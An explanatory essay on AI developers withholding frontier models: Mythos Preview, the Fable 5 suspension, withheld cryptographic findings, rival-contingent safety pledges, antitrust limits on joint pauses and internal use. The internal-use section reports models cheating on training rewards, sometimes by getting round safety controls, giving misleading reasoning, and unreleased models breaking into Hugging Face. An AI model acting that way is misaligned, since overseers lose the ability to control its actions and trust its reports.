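### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model with much clearer potential for harm. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of 7 April, described it as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27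 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

Anthropic gave details only of flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that it matches the hash and that Anthropic therefore had the document in April. This makes the claim credible without revealing what it is about, but it proves only what the company had written down, not how the model found the flaw.

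Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and set a price for participants' usage beyond that.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers less committed to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to start fixing flaws before then. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarised this as giving the whole software industry time to prepare. Second, Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available,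 but hoped to release models of the same class once such safeguards worked. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

### How far ahead Mythos was

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to measure Anthropic's lead from public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by then public, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

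Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

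Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where models were already improving fast.

Whether a rival had matched Mythos by June depended on the version used for comparison. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version that some testers had used, but well behind the version Anthropic gave its partners. Some older benchmarks did not show this gap because both models scored near the maximum. A clearer sign that a rival had matched Mythos came on 1 September, almost five months after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that the company would at first limit the strongest of those abilities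 to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Claude Fable 5 and the June suspension

Anthropic held back Mythos-class models for nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) described it as the first such model that ordinary customers could use. Its safeguards blocked certain requests about hacking and biology. More controversially, the model also gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI.

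In April Anthropic had warned that defending the world's software might take years. That work can't have been finished by June, so progress on safeguards, the second of its two conditions, must have allowed the release. Competition may also have influenced the date, since Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to start selling its best technology, but the company did not present the launch as a response to any rival.

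Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and its companion model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). The order was narrower than the government withdrawal of Fable 5 that some reports describe, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the order might require AI companies to start checking their users' nationality, which would explain why Anthropic couldn't cut off only the foreign ones.

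Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by using Fable 5 to obtain information on how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic objected that other capable models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic later restored access.

Anthropic had decided that its condition for release was met, but within days a government with different information, or a different view of the risk, overruled it. A developer that holds a system in reserve and promises to deploy it if a rival deploys may likewise be prevented from keeping that promise.

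The public can use a model of the same class, but Anthropic still limits the least restricted use of it to people it has approved. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access with fewer blocks on hacking requests, and the original Glasswing members are moving into one of those tiers.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the third case, the companies are withholding knowledge. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

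The companies named no algorithms, methods or exact dates. They have restricted internal access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop public and internal models from helping to develop such attacks.

The companies told the US government first, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public found out on 2 December, three days before the companies confirmed the discoveries, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so delaying publication of the attack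 protects only people who use the time to switch.

Many others acted without knowing what the weakness was. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the call for a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages, and quotes an American official saying nobody needed to hoard food.

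These precautions gave outsiders clues. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use a type of key called P-256. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so anyone who could work out an authority's private key could impersonate any site. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about one in four unexpired web certificates came under the affected authorities. Google cited only greater urgency and emerging attacks, but a company does not make that much of the web replace its certificates in little more than three months without a strong reason.

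P-256 is a form of elliptic curve cryptography. Its nominal strength is 128 bits, meaning that the best publicly known attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each lost bit halves the work. A method that removed 40 bits would make the attack about a trillion times easier, but it would still take a huge amount of computation. By 4 December, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), an engineer's blog post, had pieced together a consensus that P-256 was probably much weaker than people had assumed, though outsiders did not know by how much. The next day, the mathematician John D. Cook observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026) that the rumours had gone from vague to specific.

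The companies could hardly have avoided showing attackers where to look, because defenders need to know which algorithm to replace urgently. Attackers still have to rediscover the withheld method, but it is uncertain how much effort that takes, particularly for a group with a strong AI model of its own.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November, but it labels the story a rumour because it relies on unnamed sources. According to the joint statement, the companies made their findings separately. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this discovery was about a month.

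Anthropic has published other cryptographic results that put nobody at immediate risk. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a standard cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. This suggests that the companies are withholding the December findings because defenders have not yet replaced the vulnerable systems. They have not said when or on what condition they will publish those findings.

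### Is withholding a form of marketing?

A company that announces a model too dangerous to sell gets attention for a product that few people can test. Researchers accused OpenAI of hype for this reason in 2019, and Anthropic faced the same accusation over Mythos. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that it left unclear how much people had helped the model find flaws. The sceptic suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public during 2026, which gave them another reason to impress investors.

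Podcast host Rob Wiblin had warned about Mythos in a video that critics called alarmist, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50. He then set out the case that they hadn't been.

People outside Anthropic could test some of its claims, which is the best reply to the sceptics. The British government's testers found a real advance in April. In June, Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that wide availability would force defenders to fix flaws much faster, but it agreed with the sceptics that the gain in finding flaws was uncertain. The cryptographic findings have had less outside scrutiny, but Google, which competes with both companies, is still putting its users and a large part of the web to considerable trouble over them.

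The charge fits GPT-2 best. OpenAI's own evidence showed little harm from the model, and its abilities look modest now. It is implausible that the companies invented or wildly exaggerated the capability in the two later cases. It is harder to dismiss the milder charge that the companies benefit from such announcements and choose their wording and timing accordingly. Companies can also earn money from restricted access, as Anthropic's price list for Glasswing participants shows. Withholding a model is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than it would be if the company gained nothing by doing so.

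### What a rival-based trigger would have done

A reserve posture would have led to different decisions in each case. If OpenAI had promised in 2019 to hold GPT-2 until someone else released an equivalent, it could have released the model on 22 August, when the Brown graduates released theirs. OpenAI waited almost eleven more weeks because it was still studying the smaller versions.

With Mythos, the parties would have had to argue over whether GPT-5.5 was comparable. Someone could have said yes using the early version and the older benchmarks, or no using Epoch AI's index. Anthropic would have had a commercial interest in saying yes, since its promise would then have allowed it to release the model without finished safeguards. If it had insisted that GPT-5.5 was not comparable, it would have had to keep Fable 5 from customers even once it considered the safeguards good enough. OpenAI faced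 the reverse situation in September, when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities even though a competitor had already put a Mythos-class model on sale.

Of the withheld capabilities, the cryptographic findings are the least suited to a policy of release when a rival releases. When a second company finds the same weakness, the danger to the public grows, and so does the need to replace the vulnerable systems before anyone publishes an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by coordinating to keep their methods secret. Few people would have believed a threat by either company to publish its method if the other did, because publication would have damaged systems that the company, its customers and its government depend on.

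## Company pledges that change when a rival goes ahead

None of the companies in those cases had promised to wait for a rival. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a general safety policy that lets the company relax its restraint in response to competitors' actions.

### Anthropic's commitment before 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

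Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version of this kind, set out what the company would do if a model crossed a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic would first try stopgaps, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If these weren't enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and if it couldn't protect the weights from theft, it would delete them. It would also pause training of any model that was at least as capable. Anthropic expected such drastic steps to be rare.

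The unilateral commitment already had an escape clause, in a footnote, of the kind the Carnegie primer recommended. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

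### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the most significant update so far.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now recommends safety standards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet faced this situation, but it gave up its unilateral commitment because it expected competitors to be careless.

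An appendix contains three narrower commitments, which all depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will do so only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
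- **Competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these pledges requires a company to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic reasonably argues that pausing alone would achieve least in that situation, but that situation is also very likely in a close race.

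A model counts as "highly capable" only if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of the automation of AI research. For example, if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. A model that was dangerous only because it could hack or help make weapons would not count.

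An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". LessWrong commenters on the post argued over whether earlier descriptions of such policies had promised a unilateral pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

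The employee is right about the text, but the defence gives others less reason to rely on such a pledge. A rival deciding whether to trust a promise of restraint has to consider how easily the company could change it.

Anthropic can still hold models back without a pledge, and it stressed in an April update that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. On 30 November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safeguards. Amodei said the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) likewise reported that the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development. The delay seems to depend on Anthropic's own progress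 rather than a rival's. The company also plans a framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), but on 2 December it still listed the July text as its current policy.

### A lead that shrinks during the delay

Like a reserve posture, Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead ends once a rival catches up. It is a weak version because Anthropic may deploy the model while still ahead if it can make the safety argument, and doesn't promise to deploy once it has lost the lead. The commitment also ends early, when a rival gets close to a comparable model rather than when it releases one. But it is stronger than a promise about external release in that it can also delay development.

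If Anthropic stops work while its competitors continue, its lead shrinks, and its commitment to delay lapses once the lead falls below the minimum it considers significant. Suppose its lead is seven months and the minimum is three. It can then wait at most four months. If the safeguards take six, the commitment lapses two months before they are ready.

Anthropic gives no figure for *s*, and the lead, *L*, is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was three to 13 months ahead of the trend in hacking. If *L* were that uncertain and *s* were three months, Anthropic could justify any delay from zero to ten months.

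### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rival clause allows it to lower the safeguards it requires before deployment. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

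Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Lowering that requirement could let the company release a model it would otherwise have held back. OpenAI's trigger is closer than Anthropic's to that of a reserve posture, because it is a rival's release, which everyone can see. But people can disagree about whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

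Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 text on 1 September. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. A competitor that skips such monitoring avoids that expense, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to use the clause.

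Google DeepMind's equivalent is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the company among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but this proviso is so broad that it could undercut any of those conditions.

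A company can also pledge to show more restraint if a rival pulls ahead. In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

### What the clauses leave open

Anthropic can't easily tell whether a competitor has a comparable model, because that depends on how much of the competitor's own research AI could take over. Anthropic says it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement. It has also revised its definition of this threshold twice since February, and said in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If Anthropic struggles to apply the threshold to its own models, it will have more trouble applying it to a rival's.

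Anthropic's standards of evidence make it easier to go ahead than to delay. It has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, but it can end the delay as soon as it stops believing it has a lead. OpenAI sets itself a higher standard for relaxing its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to let anyone else check the evidence.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and what to do next. If their case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, must also approve it. Outside experts must review a report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information. They can publish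 their disagreements but can't stop a release.

It is also unclear whether a company would resume its restraint if the rival backed down. On a plain reading, Anthropic's pledge to delay would apply again if the company regained a clear lead, though it might have released the model by then. OpenAI's conditions don't cover a rival that withdraws its system or improves the safeguards. This could easily happen, as Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June before Anthropic disabled it. If a competitor had relaxed its own safeguards during those three days because it considered Fable 5's inadequate, it would have had no rule for what to do once Fable 5 was disabled.

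### Ways a company could bind itself

All twelve company policies covered by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for later changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though it called several of the changes minor. Its board approves each change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. To make a firmer promise, a company would have to let someone outside its management enforce it.

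**Charter clauses.** A company could write the promise into its certificate of incorporation. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, the directors and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally amend the certificate, though the certificate can require a larger majority. A stock market listing would bring in shareholders who bought mainly for the return and might vote to remove a clause that reduced profits. It could also spread the votes so widely that a large majority would be hard to assemble. Both effects would depend largely on the voting rights of the new shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose, but generally only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose.

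A trust or non-profit with a veto could block changes to a company's pledge. Anthropic's trust gained the power to request outside reviews in April 2026, but it has no veto over changes to the policy. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Formal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

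**Contracts with penalties.** A developer could be liable for breaking a legally binding commitment, as Alaga and Schuett note. If it would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, a $2 billion penalty would be enough to deter the release, because everyone would notice it. If it could gain the same amount from secret internal use with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $4 billion. American courts often refuse to enforce penalties far above the other party's likely loss. The other party could also waive the payment, and if that party were a competitor, the contract could violate antitrust law.

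The developer could put the model's weights in escrow, giving the only usable copy to a third party that would return it if a rival deployed. This would prevent internal use and let the third party judge the rival's conduct. But the developer would still have the data, code and staff to train a replacement, and nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy. The third party would also become a target for thieves.

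California's SB 53 requires large developers to "comply with" the safety frameworks they publish. This gives a published pledge some legal force, but the companies write the frameworks and can rewrite them. Anthropic also covers some of its legal duties in separate documents, so the law may not reach its commitments about competitors. A legislature could restrict deployment directly, and shareholders couldn't vote that away, but a later legislature could repeal the law and Congress could override a state's. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

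The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

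### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

Companies could avoid many of these problems by holding back together. In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against such a deal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement between competitors not to release their models is an agreement to keep products off the market.

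A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

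A single company's promise to wait for a rival raises little antitrust risk, because it involves no agreement. Matching promises carry more risk. If two companies each promise to hold a model until the other releases one, neither goes first and both models stay off the market indefinitely. Safety advocates may want that result, but a cartel would also keep products off the market. Parallel promises don't prove an agreement by themselves, but a customer who sued could point to any private talks about the wording as evidence of one.

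The most developed proposal for joint restraint is Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme from 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it while the others pause work on similar models. All the developers also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They resume work once they have understood the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In a reserve posture, by contrast, one developer's deployment frees the others to deploy.

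The legal risk depends on how much the developers commit to. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, but also little effect. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs its own contract with an auditor, which tests the models and tells everyone when one fails. Alaga and Schuett thought that using a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a direct agreement, but points out that one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.
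- **A collective agreement.** The developers promise each other to pause. This is the riskiest version, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output.
- **A legal duty.** The law requires developers to run the tests and pause. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears.

Firm commitments, notice to competitors, verification and penalties would make a joint pause more effective. Felstead's main worry is that these measures would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

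The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could explain in new guidance when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. That guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private customers from suing, so companies would still face some risk.

Congress could remove more of that risk by requiring all frontier developers to stop at defined capability thresholds. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits on self-improving AI and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. In June, Felstead saw no sign that a law requiring pauses was imminent. He also opposed a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

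## Unreleased models at work inside AI companies

A company that keeps a model off the market usually still uses it internally. Unlike gas shells stored in a depot, a withheld model can do useful work every day, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for security flaws. Some of that work goes into building the next model.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Those models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. A middle position was to keep future models for internal use.

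Restricting a model to its developer's staff keeps criminals from asking it for help with an attack. But two of the problems Mills describes can occur without public access. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety controls. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes omit reasoning or give a misleading version of it. A model with these faults could do more damage inside the company than outside, because staff may give it access to research code and powerful computers. Unreleased models carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

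Anthropic's spokesperson accepted this point, saying the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, a statement that does not address internal use. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

The sources were anonymous, but outsiders can check some of what the models have produced. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

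In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because of a sign error. OpenAI published the results without releasing the model. These successes are weaker evidence about AI research, because mathematics is unusually easy to check, while an AI experiment can take weeks and people may disagree about what it means.

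### Why rivals may see preparation

Semafor reports that Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code and proposes research directions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival, and its withheld model lets it do research 20% faster than the rival can. Measured in months of the rival's progress, the lead grows by 0.2 months every month. More generally, if the developer works *a* times as fast as its rival, a lead of *L* months becomes

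*L* + (*a* − 1)*t*

after *t* months. In the example, the lead after ten months is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 months, and customers have seen nothing new. If the developer had locked the model away and worked at its rival's speed, the lead would still be three months.

METR's figure can't be used as *a*, because it compares Anthropic's progress with and without AI, and rivals use AI too. The lead depends on how much better the withheld model is than whatever the rival uses for the same work. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's report to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points on the chart's capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable 5 was off sale. But this estimate compares only Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's internal models may have been just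 as far ahead of its public ones, in which case neither company gained on the other.

The effect on research speed is also uncertain. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported early evidence that AI could not yet automate AI research. If people still have to choose experiments and interpret results, a better model may speed them up only modestly. Holding a model back also costs revenue that could have paid for more chips, although it frees the computers that would have served customers.

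A rival can't see any of these quantities clearly. It knows that the holder has a strong model and says it won't sell it, and that the holder's researchers probably use it. A company preparing to pull further ahead would behave the same way, so a cautious rival has good reason to treat the announcement as a warning and speed up, even if the holder sincerely wants to slow down. In the compliance condition, internal use increases *g*, the gain from holding the model. If the promise doesn't cover internal use, the holder can take that gain without breaking the promise.

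Brinton's proposed remedy is to let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. A withheld model then could not help build its successor, so rivals would have much less to fear from it. But a company that wanted to use its new model for research would have to release it first, which would create a strong incentive to sell dangerous models early and put the public at risk.

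### Power in the hands of a few companies

If AI companies never release their best models, they could make discoveries before anyone else, find weaknesses in other organisations' software and decide who gets help. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before the public or the US government did. Other organisations could not buy the tools these companies had for finding such flaws.

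Executives at both companies have acknowledged the risk of concentrated power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in August that he believed AI naturally tended to concentrate economic power, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the largest developers and favoured smaller ones.

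Competition between products does less to spread power when companies keep their best models for themselves. Mills mentions one suggested compromise, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science or mathematics. The developer would still choose which questions the models worked on.

Public release is only a partial solution, because the developer sets the price and can cut customers off. It lets independent researchers study the model and competitors' customers use it, but it also gives the same abilities to people who want to do harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason.

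A reserve posture is most worrying for everyone else when the company holding the model is strongest. The company keeps the model to itself until a rival deploys something comparable, so its exclusive use lasts about as long as its lead. A company two years ahead would have the model to itself for about two years, or longer if the model helped it extend its lead.

### The waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models do routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have at AI companies for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and he thinks no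 company should let it.

After a developer trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", the proposed law would make the developer wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that the company may extend. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that it has an exception for safety and security work. Amodei argues that even two weeks prevents the "tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next, and gives researchers time to study it. Reece (2026) agrees in *Today's AI safety posts* that the trial would limit the recursive part of the process. Part of Häggström's complaint is that Amodei recommends the longer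 wait for everyone but won't adopt it without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

Anthropic had Mythos Preview in-house for at least 42 days before announcing it. If those 42 days had begun when training finished, a 14-day wait would have left 28 days for capabilities research before the public knew the model existed, and a 60-day wait would have left none. Even so, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the longer wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

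The exception is sensible, because a company should test a new model before relying on it, and the model may be the best tool for finding its own developer's security flaws. But safety and capabilities research overlap. For example, a better method for stopping a model from cheating on its training tests makes the model safer and training more effective. Anthropic's staff would have to decide how to classify such work, and outsiders would find it hard to challenge their decision.

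The starting date also leaves room for evasion. Developers save checkpoints, or copies of the weights, throughout training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful as the finished model. If the wait began only when training ended, a company could use that checkpoint before then. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that addresses both problems. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use, and for a fixed number of days afterward it could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model already causing damage.

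This rule would delay ordinary internal work as well as research on new models, so it would burden a company more than Anthropic's trial does. It would also be more reassuring to a rival, because a ban on nearly all use is easier to describe than a ban on one purpose and leaves the developer less to gain from mislabeling a capabilities project.

### What Anthropic delayed

News reports on 30 November differed on the other main announcement in Amodei's essay. Johnson reported a six-week delay to a model's public release, and Eadicicco described a pause in releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay to pretraining. The essay describes delays to both release and pretraining, along with limits on internal use, but the six-week figure applies to pretraining.

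| Anthropic's step | What it holds up | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Training of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | Public launch of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | During further testing and work on monitoring |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

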